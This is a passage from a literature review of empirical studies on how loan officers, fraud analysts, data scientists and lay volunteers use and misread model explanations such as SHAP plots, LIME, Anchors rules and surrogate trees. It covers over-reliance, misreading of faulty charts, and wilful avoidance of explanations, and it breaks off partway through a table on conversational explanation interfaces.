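Neither difference was significant. The path had a slight advantage, but everyone saw the SHAP list first and may have improved with practice. The correct answers were the features the explanation had mentioned, so the error score measures careful reading more than understanding of the model.

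Participants also read the complete rules for two other trees. They rated these about as understandable as the single paths but made more errors, and the error score reached 0.30 for the larger tree. Most participants belonged to groups that rated the complete rules highest. A lender that asked customers which explanation they preferred could therefore choose the one they misread most.

Neither study measured stated trust in the model or whether people caught its mistakes. We found no study that compared full decision trees with contribution plots on either measure among comparable readers. The direct evidence on trees and plots therefore covers only comprehension, and it shows no clear advantage for either.

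### Loan officers and a surrogate tree

In *An Explanation Framework for Interpretable Credit Scoring*, Demajo, Vella and Dingli (2021) trained a black-box model on FICO's home equity data, then interviewed seven loan and risk officers at banks and other financial institutions in Malta about it. The officers saw a surrogate tree of the whole model, an Anchors rule for one applicant, and two similar past applications with known outcomes.

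| Explanation | How well it clarified the prediction (out of 5) | How much it increased trust (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate tree | 4.4 | 3.7 |
| Anchors rule | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| Similar past applications | 3.3 | 3.7 |

The rule led in trust by only one point, which came from one officer. Six of the seven officers preferred the tree diagram to the same logic written as a list of rules, which agrees with the earlier finding that people struggle with trees in plain text. But overall they liked the Anchors rule best, perhaps because it was about the applicant they were judging. Several suggested combining the two by highlighting the applicant's path in the tree. Two disliked the past applications because they thought every case was different.

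None of the officers saw a contribution plot. Demajo and colleagues calculated SHAP values but used them only to build the surrogate tree. They also showed an Anchors rule to 100 members of the public, who imagined that the lender had refused them. These people gave the rule an average of 70% for increasing their trust, but they saw no tree or plot for comparison.

With each explanation, all seven officers agreed with the model's loan decision. The researchers take this as evidence that the explanations were correct and easy to understand. But officers who followed the model without thinking would have given the same answers, and the interviews did not test whether the officers would reject a bad recommendation.

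They had reason to be careful with the surrogate tree, because it agreed with the real model on only 90% of applications, the same figure Rudin uses in her argument against post-hoc explanations. The Anchors rules have a similar problem. The original rules averaged 35 conditions, and the researchers cut them to about four so that people could read them. They describe the short rules as 100% complete, but they checked each one only against the applicant it explained. An officer who applied such a rule to the next file could not be sure the model would make the same decision.

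## Data scientists and fraud analysts working with contribution plots

Lay readers understood contribution plots better than rules or sensitivity plots, but most of them knew little about machine learning, and nobody asked them to find a fault in a model. Experience seems to help specialists read a plot more than it helps them question what they see, even though data scientists know how models go wrong and fraud analysts decide every day whether to believe a score.

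### Faults planted in the data

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about common problems in their work, then built these problems into a task for 11 people with machine learning experience. The task used models that predicted from 1994 US census records whether a person earned more than $50,000. Five participants used SHAP plots of a model made of many trees. The other six had an additive model, which sums a separate curve for each feature, and used charts of the curves and of each feature's contribution. Everyone received a printed tutorial.

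| Problem | How the researchers introduced it | Noticed by (out of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age | 4 |
| Duplicate categories | Gave federal employees three different labels | 1 |
| Redundant features | Included education twice, in two forms | 3 |
| Arbitrary groups | Sorted weekly working hours into four broad bands | 3 |
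| Outdated data | Asked whether the model would still work today | 10 |
| Too few examples | Asked how to improve the model on the basis of 20 mistakes | 8 |

The researchers gave credit for any mention of confusion, suspicion or a need for more testing. Even so, participants noticed the four faults planted in the data only 11 times out of a possible 44. They did much better on the last two problems, which can be recognized from general experience. On average, they rated their confidence that they understood the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

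So many high earners now had a recorded age of 38 that the model's predictions jumped at that age, and the plots showed the jump accurately. One participant who saw it wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another compared average ages in the dataset, found that they agreed with SHAP, and gave the highest confidence rating. But the dataset contained the false ages, so this check could only confirm that the model had learned from them. If a lender made the same mistake, every applicant who was really 38 would get a distorted score, and comparing the plot with the applicant's file would not reveal the error.

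Redundant features are harder to see in a plot. Suppose the invented lender records each collection account twice, under two names, and its model uses both equally. The same SHAP calculation as before now replaces the applicant's 24-point bar with two bars of 11.5 points, and shrinks the bar for low credit use from −3 to −2. Her risk is still 40%, but the account looks half as important to anyone who reads the bars separately.

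Several participants trusted the software because it was popular. One said they did not fully understand what SHAP values were, but assumed that the developers had a good reason to show them. Only two participants largely stopped relying on the tools. One of them could not work out how SHAP calculated its values and wanted to go back and check every answer.

Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, propose a way to test whether readers are to blame for such failures. They train an algorithm to detect a fault, such as wrongly filled-in missing values, from the same explanations that people would see. If the algorithm cannot learn to do this, the explanations may not contain enough information. A lack of information is unlikely to explain why some participants accepted the jump at 38, because they had seen it.

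### Charts with the wrong labels

Kaur, Nori and colleagues then surveyed 197 people who had experience with machine learning. Participants again used either the additive model or SHAP. About half saw the correct charts. The rest saw charts on which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared to be the most important.

Despite the tutorials, few participants could accurately describe what the charts showed. Those with the additive model answered factual questions about the charts more accurately than those with SHAP and reported less mental effort. The two groups had different models of about equal accuracy, so the advantage may come from the model, the design of the charts or both.

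People who saw the wrong labels were less confident that the model was reasonable, so they took some notice of the content. But they were no more likely to mention a suspicion, and they considered the model just as ready for use. About two thirds of all survey participants rated readiness favourably. One person who saw mislabelled SHAP charts used them to build a story about education, marriage and race, and concluded that it "makes actual sense".

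Some participants based their rating on the model's accuracy. This is normally sensible but was probably misleading here, because an age of 38 would have helped the model identify high earners in the test data too. The ratings were also hypothetical, and a data scientist might check a real lending model more carefully before deploying it. More experienced participants were somewhat less inclined to approve the model when the charts made no sense.

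### Less time and worse answers

In a later experiment, reported in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) gave 119 machine learning practitioners a similar task with the census data, including the false ages and the duplicated education feature. The control group was given no explanations and had to find or write code for any they wanted. Two groups had ready-made charts, either from SHAP or from an additive model, and two had interactive dashboards with many ways to explore the data.

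People with the ready-made charts spent about a fifth as much time on the task as the control group, and their answers about the data and the model were 17% less accurate. People who used the dashboards also settled for inaccurate answers, although the researchers had expected the dashboards to encourage more careful thought. The dashboard users reported more mental effort and found the tools harder to use.

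The time saved isn't a bad sign in itself, since the control group had to work out much of what the charts showed the others. The loss of accuracy is more serious. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues attribute it to satisficing, or accepting the first answer that seems good enough. They illustrate this with a model that predicts who survived the sinking of the *Titanic*. A reader asked what would reverse the prediction for a 37-year-old survivor might suggest changing the passenger's age to 70, because older passengers were less likely to survive. That is plausible but wrong for this passenger, who travelled first class. A reader with a chart of the general effect of age can use it to justify that answer and look no further.

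Experience with machine learning or explanation tools did not protect people from such mistakes. By contrast, experience helped somewhat in the 2020 survey, and more experienced participants interpreted SHAP explanations better in the study of apartment prices by Jalali and colleagues. The tasks may account for the difference. Jalali and colleagues tested whether people could use an explanation that was working as intended, whereas the 2024 task also required them to question the data behind the explanation. In the 2024 study, people who answered accurately tended to be more sceptical and less confident, although this finding was exploratory.

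Better instruction might still help. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021), based on interviews with ten practitioners, argues that even experienced people need well-designed tutorials. Most of the ten used a new explanation tool successfully, although they struggled with some of the basic statistics. But the participants in the 2020 study had a tutorial and still missed most of the planted faults. A tutorial that asks people to find what is wrong with faulty models may be more useful than one about what the bars mean.

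### Fraud analysts and real payments

Fraud analysts use models that other people have built, so their work is closer to a loan officer's than to a data scientist's. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) tested three professional analysts on real payments to an online retailer. The retailer's model automatically approves or rejects the clearest cases, and analysts review the rest. The three analysts reviewed payments first with only the data, then with the model's score added, and finally with an explanation as well.

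The explanations came from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter. TreeInterpreter uses the path method that Lundberg and colleagues rejected. All three had the same format, a list of six features, shown in red if they raised the risk of fraud and green if they lowered it.

| Display | Correct decisions | Fraud caught | Seconds per decision | Agreement between analysts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62% | 36% | 59.5 | 0.41 |
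| Data and score | 51% | 25% | 44.6 | −0.02 |
| With LIME | 59% | 27% | 50.3 | 0.53 |
| With SHAP | 60% | 31% | 45.7 | 0.15 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 57% | 26% | 43.0 | 0.30 |

The researchers had chosen equal numbers of fraudulent and legitimate payments, so guessing would have been right half the time. With the score alone, the analysts saved 15 seconds per decision, but their accuracy fell from 62% to 51%. This fall was significant only at the lenient 10% level that the researchers had set (p = 0.08). The explanations seemed to recover most of the lost accuracy, but none of these gains over the score alone was statistically significant.

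The agreement figure is 1 when the three analysts always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. It was highest with LIME, possibly because LIME included the same feature in 90% of its explanations, so the analysts kept seeing the same reason. The figure is based on a few dozen shared payments at most, and it doesn't measure whether the analysts' decisions were correct.

The analysts rated LIME lowest for helping them decide quickly, and they were slower with it than with SHAP or TreeInterpreter, so their opinions about speed were a fair guide to their behaviour. It would have been harder for them to judge which reasons were right, because the methods often listed different features for the same payment. LIME shared only 41% of its listed features with SHAP and 24% with TreeInterpreter.

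### The same analysts in a more realistic test

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the experiment with the same analysts, retailer and explanation methods. The new team included several of the original researchers. They made five main changes:

- They kept the real fraud rate among reviewed payments, which was 15%.
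- They let analysts pass a doubtful payment to a senior colleague, as they do at work. The researchers assumed that the colleague would decide correctly after ten minutes.
- They measured how much money the mistakes would cost.
- They added two sham explanations. One listed random features, and the other listed irrelevant details such as the last two digits of an internet address.
- They used 500 payments per display instead of 200 or 300.

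To calculate the cost of mistakes, the researchers assumed that a good customer's future business is worth three times the current payment. A legitimate payment of $100 is therefore worth $400 to the retailer. Blocking it costs $80 on average, because the retailer has a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing the customer's future business (0.5 × $100 + 0.1 × $300). Approving a fraudulent payment of $100 costs $300. The final measure is the total cost as a percentage of what the retailer could have earned from the legitimate payments.

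Suppose an analyst reviews 20 payments of $100, three of them fraudulent. The 17 legitimate ones are worth $6,800. She loses 4.4% of that if she misses one fraud and 1.2% if she blocks one legitimate payment, although either way 19 of her 20 decisions are correct. If she approves everything, she loses 13.2% but is right 85% of the time, which is more accurate than the real analysts were with any display.

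| Display | Revenue lost | Seconds per decision | Correct decisions | Fraud caught | Passed to a senior analyst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 79.2 | 76.6% | 48.6% | 5.9% |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 51.3 | 82.2% | 49.3% | 2.2% |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 | 81.9% | 38.4% | 3.2% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 | 80.9% | 40.5% | 2.8% |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 | 83.2% | 38.7% | 2.6% |
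| With random features | 9.0% | 56.3 | 82.7% | 38.7% | 1.2% |
| With irrelevant details | 9.7% | 62.2 | 81.2% | 29.9% | 1.6% |

The analysts were again slowest with the data alone, but this time they were fastest with the score and no explanation. They were also significantly more accurate with the score than without it. None of the genuine explanations significantly changed their accuracy or the revenue lost, and SHAP and TreeInterpreter slowed them by about 15 seconds. The results with the sham explanations were similar.

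The analysts nevertheless felt better informed. They said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone, 27% with SHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME, although the difference for SHAP was not significant. With the sham explanations, they were less confident than with the genuine ones and rated their information as poorer than with no explanation at all. They could therefore tell nonsense from a reasonable list of features. But they didn't pass more payments to a senior colleague when they doubted the information, or fewer when they felt surer.

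### Why the two experiments disagree

Amarasinghe and colleagues say that the earlier experiment found a significant gain in accuracy from explanations. Jesus and colleagues report that the gain over the score alone was not significant, so the two experiments' results on explanations are more similar than they first appear. The experiments differ mainly in the effect of the score, which seemed to lower accuracy by 11 percentage points in the first and raised it by almost 6 in the second.

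The choice of cases probably explains much of this. With the score, the analysts in the first experiment approved about 77% of payments. Half the payments in the sample were fraudulent, so approving that many meant getting at least 27% of decisions wrong. At the real fraud rate, the minimum would be 8%. Analysts used to the real rate could easily have approved too many payments in a sample with more than three times as much fraud. An experiment that gave loan officers equal numbers of good and bad borrowers could mislead in the same way.

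The effect of measuring lost revenue instead of accuracy is easier to isolate, because the researchers applied both measures to the same decisions. In the second experiment, the score helped the analysts block fewer legitimate payments, but they caught almost the same share of fraud. Their accuracy therefore rose significantly, while the revenue lost fell by only 0.6 percentage points, which could be chance. The retailer mostly saved time, and most of that saving depended on the analysts' option to refer payments to a senior analyst. At ten minutes per referral, the drop in referrals accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved per decision.

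If the analysts had done better with SHAP, the reason might only have been that something new on the screen made them slow down and look again. The first design could not have ruled this out, but the sham explanations, which used random features, would have shown whether the content of the explanation mattered.

The second experiment still can't rule out an effect of explanations. Each display had only about 75 fraudulent payments. With the genuine explanations, the analysts caught roughly 40% of the fraud rather than 49%, a difference that would matter if real but is too uncertain to rely on. The three analysts also saw the displays in a fixed order, with SHAP as the first explanation and the sham ones last. They may have been slower with SHAP because it was new, and later learned to skip the explanations.

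Interviews after the experiment support this to some extent. One analyst stopped using explanations that made no sense and worked faster as a result, while another checked each one against the data. The analysts wanted to know how reliable the explanations had been in the past and suggested putting the important facts on one screen. At work, unlike in the experiment, they get regular feedback on their mistakes, so they might learn to use the explanations better over time.

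The format of a contribution plot may not suit the task. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023) compared the features that the same three methods list with those that analysts consider important. The match was about 40% lower for legitimate payments than for fraudulent ones, because analysts who see no sign of fraud give all the features similar weight. A plot with six bars summarises that judgement poorly. It would be just as poor a summary for a loan officer who approves an applicant because nothing in the file looks wrong.

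### What staff and legal experts say

A company that only surveyed its staff could reach a very different conclusion. In *Stakeholder-centric explanations for black-box decisions*, Haas, Hegestweiler and colleagues (2024) added SHAP explanations to a BMW system that suggests how much the company should contribute to repair costs as a gesture of goodwill. They surveyed 23 people: 11 who used the system's suggestions, six who built such models, and six in roles such as management and auditing. The typical respondent agreed that the explanation had increased their trust, would lead them to follow the suggestion, and would help them finish faster.

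The survey did not measure decisions, so it cannot show whether staff would follow a bad suggestion as readily as a good one. The fraud analysts give some reason to doubt the expected gain in speed. The BMW staff had helped to design the explanations, and Haas and colleagues think this improved the staff's attitude to the system. The researchers warn that greater trust could lead to over-reliance, and suggest monitoring decisions for signs that assessors always follow the model or always reject it.

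BMW already used a system of rules for these decisions, so the researchers had expected staff to prefer rule-based explanations. Staff were at least as receptive to feature importance, probably because the old rules had become too complicated over a decade. They also preferred SHAP results as text rather than as a chart, although the text ranked the features without showing how much each one counted. People who have worked with an overcomplicated set of rules may not share the common assumption that rules are easy to understand.

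People can also rate an explanation favourably without understanding it well. In *XALIGN* (2026), three people tried a new plot on weather data. All three strongly agreed that they would use it for other data, and all agreed that it would help them avoid trusting a model too much. But only one agreed that "I understand why the model made this prediction", and the other two were unsure. Conversely, in the apartment study by Jalali and colleagues, ten participants said they could not use the explanations, yet they did significantly better than others at identifying the model's mistakes.

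Legal experts were less satisfied with their explanations than the BMW staff were. *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) reports on nine questionnaires and six interviews with experts on AI and law, who were shown several explanations of an automated credit decision, including SHAP. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information, and they did not agree that any one method satisfied the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law.

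The experts judged compliance mainly by whether an explanation would help applicants exercise their rights. Under the GDPR, these include the right to have a person review certain fully automated decisions and the right to contest them. This is a more demanding standard than whether staff like an explanation, but the study tested it only by asking experts. It did not have applicants use SHAP explanations to contest refusals, or reviewers decide whether the objections were right.

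## Volunteers in the role of lender

The fraud analysts saw an explanation whether they wanted one or not. If a lender instead puts the explanation behind a button, its format matters only to the officers who press the button. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, studied the choice to view an explanation, using online volunteers who acted as loan officers and decided on real $10,000 loans from a private US lender.

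### A prediction with or without its reasons

Each volunteer considered two unemployed borrowers, one of whom an AI had classed as low risk and the other as high risk. Volunteers could follow the AI and approve one loan, or override it and approve both, under the plan that Chan (2025) registered as *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment*. If Chan drew a volunteer's response at random, that volunteer's answers alone would determine what the lender did. Chan excluded anyone who misunderstood this.

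The plan called for 2,500 people from Prolific, the panel that the FCA researchers also used. It varied four things:

- Half of the volunteers worked for a fixed bonus, and half for a bonus that depended on repayment.
- The two borrowers differed in race and gender or, in a comparison group, in whether their phone numbers were odd or even.
- Some volunteers always saw an explanation, some never did, and others could choose. Those with a choice might read a hint that the AI used financial factors, a hint that it used demographic ones, or no hint.
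- The simplest explanation was a vague description of how a neural network predicts risk. The others added a SHAP account of why the AI had classed one borrower as high risk, based on financial facts alone or on race and gender as well.

A smaller group also had to decide whether to see the prediction. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* reports that about 80% of volunteers asked for it, but only about 45% of those who could have an explanation asked for one. People on the repayment bonus asked for the prediction more often than people on the fixed bonus, and for the explanation less often. When the instructions drew attention to checking the AI for fairness, they were about 10 percentage points more likely to skip the explanation.

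Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, a summary in an online research library, gives the gap as 8.8 percentage points, or 19.5%. These figures are consistent with demand for explanations falling from about 45% to 36%.

Volunteers overrode the AI more often when the explanation showed that it had penalized a borrower for being non-White or female. Altiorem reports that the share who treated the two borrowers equally rose by 7.4 percentage points, or 40.6%, which implies a rise from about 18% to 26%. The increase remained when Chan controlled for how accurate people expected the AI to be. But on these figures, about three quarters of the people who learned about the penalty still treated the borrowers unequally.

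In the study of the biased census model, people who noticed the role of sex trusted the model less, but nobody had to act on what they noticed. Some of Chan's volunteers did act, approving both loans even though the AI's recommendation was the profitable one. They accepted a higher risk of default to treat the borrowers alike. If an experiment scored only repayments, the explanation would appear to have done harm.

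### Why people on the repayment bonus looked away

The fixed bonus was $0.50, and the repayment bonus was $1.00. The prediction could help a lender earn the dollar by showing which borrower was more likely to repay. If the explanation revealed that the prediction depended partly on race and gender, she would have to give up the safer choice or knowingly profit from the penalty. By not looking, she could make the safer choice and still think of herself as fair. Chan describes the pattern as consistent with wilful ignorance.

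The gap between the two pay groups almost vanished when phone numbers replaced race and gender, and it shrank when Chan framed the explanation as purely financial. People may also skip an explanation because they are in a hurry, but haste should produce the same gap whatever the explanation contains.

But wilful ignorance accounts only for the difference between the pay groups. More than half of the volunteers who were offered an explanation turned it down, and many of them probably just didn't think it was worth reading.

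Participants could show disapproval of a selfish decision by paying one cent to take a dollar from the person who made it. According to Altiorem, they took 13.3% of the earnings of people on the repayment bonus who had accepted a biased recommendation. The penalty was 51% higher for those who had chosen not to find out whether race and gender mattered.

Larger rewards do not always make people less careful. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that people over-rely less when checking is easy. They also found less over-reliance in a maze task when each correct answer earned 50 cents instead of one cent. The people solving the mazes had no reason to fear what they might learn. A bank that ties loan officers' pay to repayment and makes explanations optional would be closer to Chan's experiment, particularly if its model uses features that officers would be uncomfortable defending.

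### Explanations that people undervalued

Chan's second experiment removed the conflict over fairness. The plan in *Value of AI Explanations* (Chan, 2025) was for 1,000 people to predict whether a past applicant had repaid a loan. The AI had labelled the applicant high risk, and participants could buy a one-line explanation naming the main feature behind the label.

Chan used a standard method to measure how much the volunteers valued the explanation. Each person states the most she would pay and then faces a randomly drawn price. If the price is no higher than her bid, she buys the explanation at that price. It is in her interest to bid what the explanation is worth to her, because a higher bid could make her overpay and a lower one could make her miss a price she would have been happy to pay.

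Each participant bid twice. Before the second bid, participants read a private note saying that the applicant had spent a two-year gap in employment on an accredited training programme. The AI had learned from data in which such gaps usually meant that an applicant had been dismissed. The AI's label was therefore suspect only if it was based mainly on the gap.

Some invented numbers show why the note makes the explanation more valuable. Suppose the gap is the main feature behind half of the high-risk labels. Without the note, an applicant labelled high risk has a 30% chance of repaying, regardless of which feature was behind the label. The participant should therefore predict default and will be right 70% of the time, with or without the explanation.

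Now suppose the note raises the chance of repayment to 80% if the gap was the reason for the label, and leaves it at 30% otherwise. If she doesn't know which is true, the chance is 55%, so she predicts repayment and is right 55% of the time. With the explanation, she can predict repayment in the first case and default in the second, and is right 75% of the time. The explanation now adds 20 points, having added nothing before the note.

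After participants read the note, their bids fell by 25.6%, the opposite of what this reasoning recommends. Bids rose only among people whom Chan had guided through the two cases, and the increase was 23.7%.

People may have felt that the note had already told them about the gap, leaving less to explain. Everyone bid without the note first, so they may also have been less curious by the second bid. But the people with guidance bid in the same order, so fading curiosity can't easily explain the whole difference. The guidance itself might have suggested that a higher bid was the right answer, in which case the 23.7% overstates how much people understood.

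The task resembles Rudin's case of an officer who knows something that isn't in the database. A path through a tree would help her, because she could see whether it included a question about employment gaps. A SHAP plot would be less reliable, because it can show a bar for a feature that is not on the path, as it did for the invented applicant's credit use. If it showed one for employment gaps, the officer might dismiss a label that the gap had not caused.

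### Adding what experts know

An officer will not have a private note about every applicant, but a lender could put general knowledge about credit on the screen. Dikmen and Burns (2022), in *The effects of domain knowledge on trust in explainable AI and task performance*, explored this in peer-to-peer lending, where people lend to one another through an online platform, using knowledge that expert decision makers had identified as relevant. Dikmen's thesis on non-experts making financial decisions, *A Cognitive Work Analysis Approach to Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, lists better task performance and a better assessment of the AI among the benefits of adding such knowledge.

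Expert advice could reduce over-reliance by giving readers the knowledge of the task that Chen and colleagues argued they need to spot a model's mistakes. In the FCA experiment, for instance, an experienced underwriter's comment on how much one collection account should matter at an income of £180,000 might have helped more than another fact about the algorithm. The lender would have to keep such advice separate from the model's reasons, or readers could assume that the model had already followed it.

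### What explanations teach people about borrowers

Readers can also get their ideas about borrowers from the explanation itself. *Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2021) tested this with an investment game. An investor and a borrower each start with 10 units of money. The investor sees up to ten of the borrower's characteristics and decides whether to hand over her money. If she keeps it, both finish with 10. If she invests, the borrower can repay her, which leaves both with 20, or refuse, which leaves the borrower with 30 and her with nothing.

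The researchers first recorded how participants invested without help and which characteristics they thought mattered most. Participants then invested with the help of an AI's predictions, and one group also saw LIME explanations. Afterwards, the researchers measured participants' beliefs and investment decisions again.

People who saw the explanations changed how they weighed the borrowers' characteristics, in line with what LIME showed them. Their beliefs about which characteristics mattered also changed, but unevenly. Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz interpret this unevenness as confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence more readily when it fits existing beliefs. Trust in the AI's accuracy also affected how much people's beliefs changed.

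Suppose a loan officer believes that a short time in a job is a bad sign and that the number of credit cards means nothing. If the plots show large bars for both, she may become more confident in her belief about jobs and hardly change her mind about cards. After a year, she would probably be worse at noticing when the model gave too much weight to time in a job. She would also be treating facts about the model as evidence about borrowers.

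Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz worry that explanations could reinforce stereotypes, and they suggest keeping sensitive personal information out of them. Chan's results are a reason for caution about that advice, because hiding the penalty on race and gender would not remove it, and volunteers could object to it only if they knew about it. A reader may take a bar beside the word "female" as a fact about women or as a fault in the model. The experiments do not establish which reading would be more common among loan officers.

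The game differs greatly from consumer lending. In the game, an investor who cares only about money should invest whenever she thinks the chance of repayment is above 50%. A lender that charges 10% interest and loses everything on a default needs a chance of about 91% to break even. Borrowers in the game also choose whether to repay, while many real borrowers default because they cannot pay. Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz kept the game abstract to limit the influence of prior knowledge and stereotypes, according to the supplement to the published study. That makes the effect of the explanations easier to isolate, but it removes much of what a credit officer would bring to the task.

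Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) also include a study in which real estate experts estimated listing prices for German apartments. It is a useful check on the results from laypeople, although the experts were not making loans either.

### Predicted profits and losses

In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022) used real lending data in a pilot study. Their model recommended whether to lend and could also estimate the dollar return from each option. They wanted to know whether people would rely on the model more when they saw these estimates.

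The 121 participants came from Prolific and did not need any knowledge of lending. Each decided on 12 past applications to LendingClub, a US peer-to-peer platform, using six features such as monthly income, credit score and interest rate. The model's recommendation was wrong for four applications, two of which it approved and two of which it refused. One group saw only the recommendation, another also saw the predicted outcomes, and a third saw how important each feature was to the model overall.

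| Display | Followed wrong recommendations | Followed correct recommendations | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 62.0% | about 80% | 65.9% |
| With predicted outcomes | 70.9% | about 84% | 65.5% |
| With feature importance | 62.5% | about 82% | 66.9% |

Over-reliance was 8.9 points higher with predicted outcomes than with the recommendation alone, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.14). With about 40 people per group, the margin of error is roughly 11 points, so the true effect could be zero or more than twice the observed difference.

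The increase came mainly from recommendations to refuse. When the predicted outcome of lending was a loss, people followed 80.6% of the recommendations with an explanation and 70.7% of the same recommendations without one. Jakubik and colleagues had expected this, because people tend to dislike losses more than they like equal gains. The evidence is again suggestive at best (p = 0.08). If the effect is real, displaying expected losses might make a lender's officers less willing to overrule a mistaken recommendation to refuse a good applicant.

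Anyone who accepted every recommendation would have been right on 8 of the 12 applications, or 66.7%. No group did meaningfully better. With the predicted outcomes, the average participant corrected 1.2 of the four wrong recommendations and reversed 1.3 of the eight correct ones. Participants in every group could tell correct recommendations from wrong ones to some extent, since they overrode a larger share of the wrong ones, but there were twice as many correct ones to reverse by mistake.

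The pilot is weak evidence about contribution plots because its feature importance scores were the same for every applicant, so they could not show what had counted in a particular case. The model consisted of trees, but participants never saw them. The answers treated as correct also came from estimates of which option would pay better, so people who disagreed with the model were partly disagreeing with another calculation.

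### Explanations that people barely read

All these experiments rest on the assumption that people look at the explanations they receive. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) made the same assumption in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* until they examined their data. Their participants predicted which Portuguese university students would drop out. They made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion, and then made a final choice. Some got no explanation, while others saw the importance of the features as highlighting in the data table, as a bar chart or as text.

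The analysis covers 283 people from Prolific, each of whom judged 15 students. In 44.8% of cases, they spent less than five seconds on the explanation. This percentage may include cases from the group that had no explanation to read, since the median time for all final choices was only 5.9 seconds. A hidden test gives more direct evidence of how closely people read. One explanation contained an instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of those shown it did not follow it.

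The test was harder than it sounds because people had little reason to read on. It appeared with the easiest student in the set, and the AI agreed with the first choice of everyone who took it. Across the experiment, people made their final choice in about half the time when the AI agreed with them than when it disagreed. A loan officer who expects to refuse an applicant may likewise skip the model's explanation for a refusal, and would then miss any error that she and the model had both made.

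People were less accurate when they read for longer. They were right in 75.1% of the final choices that took under two seconds and 66.8% of those that took over 20 seconds, perhaps because they spent longer on hard cases. Overall accuracy rose from 65.5% before the AI's suggestion to 72.3% after it, no better than the AI's own 73%.

The bar charts and the text did affect decisions, though. When the AI's answer differed from their first choice, people shown a bar chart had about five times the odds of switching to the AI's answer as people given no explanation, and people shown text had between six and seven times the odds. Both estimates are very uncertain, and the confidence interval for the bar chart runs from 1.2 to 21. Text was especially persuasive for people with no experience of AI, who switched in 76.7% of cases when the AI was right and 73.3% when it was wrong, so they were evidently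 not using the explanation to tell right answers from wrong ones.

The comparison of formats has another weakness. The researchers tested bar charts and text in a second round, with a different AI from the first. In the first round, they had fixed the suggestions in advance and then worked out the highlighting to fit them. Some of the difference between the displays may therefore come from the suggestions or the content of the explanations rather than their format.

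How much a lender gains from a better format depends on how many officers open the explanation and read it. Suppose a new display helps an extra 20% of careful readers catch a certain mistake. If 45% of officers ask for the explanation, as in Chan's experiment, and 55% of those spend at least five seconds on it, roughly the share of cases in which people did so in Spillner and colleagues' study, only about 5% of all officers gain. These rates come from different tasks and will not transfer exactly to a bank. Still, the FCA experiment showed every participant an explanation and paid for correct answers, so the differences it found between formats may be larger than a lender would see if officers could ignore the explanation. Any harmful effects may also be smaller at a lender, unless the mere presence of an explanation persuades people who have not read it.

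### How far volunteers can stand in for credit officers

Volunteers are most useful for finding out whether an effect can occur. Chan could randomly assign people to different bonuses and offer them different explanations of the same loans, which few banks would allow. When one bonus reduces demand for explanations but has little effect once phone numbers replace race and gender, it is hard to attribute the difference to who took part. Credit officers also want to earn their bonuses and to think of themselves as fair, so I expect some of them would avoid explanations too.

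The size of the effect could differ at a bank, so the 45% of Chan's volunteers who asked for an explanation is a poor forecast of how many loan officers would. The volunteers had at most a dollar at stake and would never meet a borrower or answer to a manager. An officer may have much more to gain from loans that perform well, which would give her a stronger reason not to look at the explanation. But she may also have to record reasons for her decisions, and her employer could check whether she opened the explanation.

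Rates of over-reliance transfer even less well. Jakubik and colleagues' model was right 85% of the time overall, but in only two thirds of the cases they chose. As with the fraud analysts, the share of cases the model gets wrong can change whether following it looks wise. Their participants also practised on only three loans and earned four cents for each correct decision. An officer with years of experience would know more about what a sensible repayment looks like, and might catch more mistakes or feel too sure of her own judgement.

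Prolific supplied the volunteers for Chan's plan, the pilot, the dropout study and the FCA experiment. People there often take many studies and earn more per hour if they finish quickly, so haste could lead participants in all of these experiments to neglect the explanations. Agreement among the experiments is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the participants had come from different sources. Loan officers with a queue of files may be just as hurried, but only experiments with employed loan evaluators can show whether they read more carefully.

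## Explanations in sentences and conversation

A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, can turn a loan model's output into a paragraph or answer an officer's questions about it. This might suit people who struggle with trees and plots. But in the dropout experiment, text persuaded people with no experience of AI about as often when the AI was wrong as when it was right.

### Talking to a loan model

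In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) asked 306 people from Prolific to judge whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. Participants saw eleven features of each applicant, such as income and credit history. They decided alone, then saw an AI's recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI was wrong about three of the ten.

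Five groups of about 61 people differed in what came with the recommendation:

- The control group got no explanation.
- The dashboard group could open five explanations from tabs: a SHAP plot, the path through a decision tree, a chart of one feature's general effect, the smallest change that would reverse the recommendation, and a tool for trying out other changes.
- The scripted chatbot group got the same five explanations by choosing questions from a menu.
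- The guided chatbot group had the same script, with prompts about the three features that had mattered most to their own first decision.
- The language model group could type any question to an assistant running on GPT-4, which picked from the same five explanations and discussed them in its own words.

| Group | Correct final decisions | Switched to the AI's answer when it was right and theirs was wrong | Kept their own answer when it was right and the AI was wrong | Minutes spent |
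|---|---|---|---|---|
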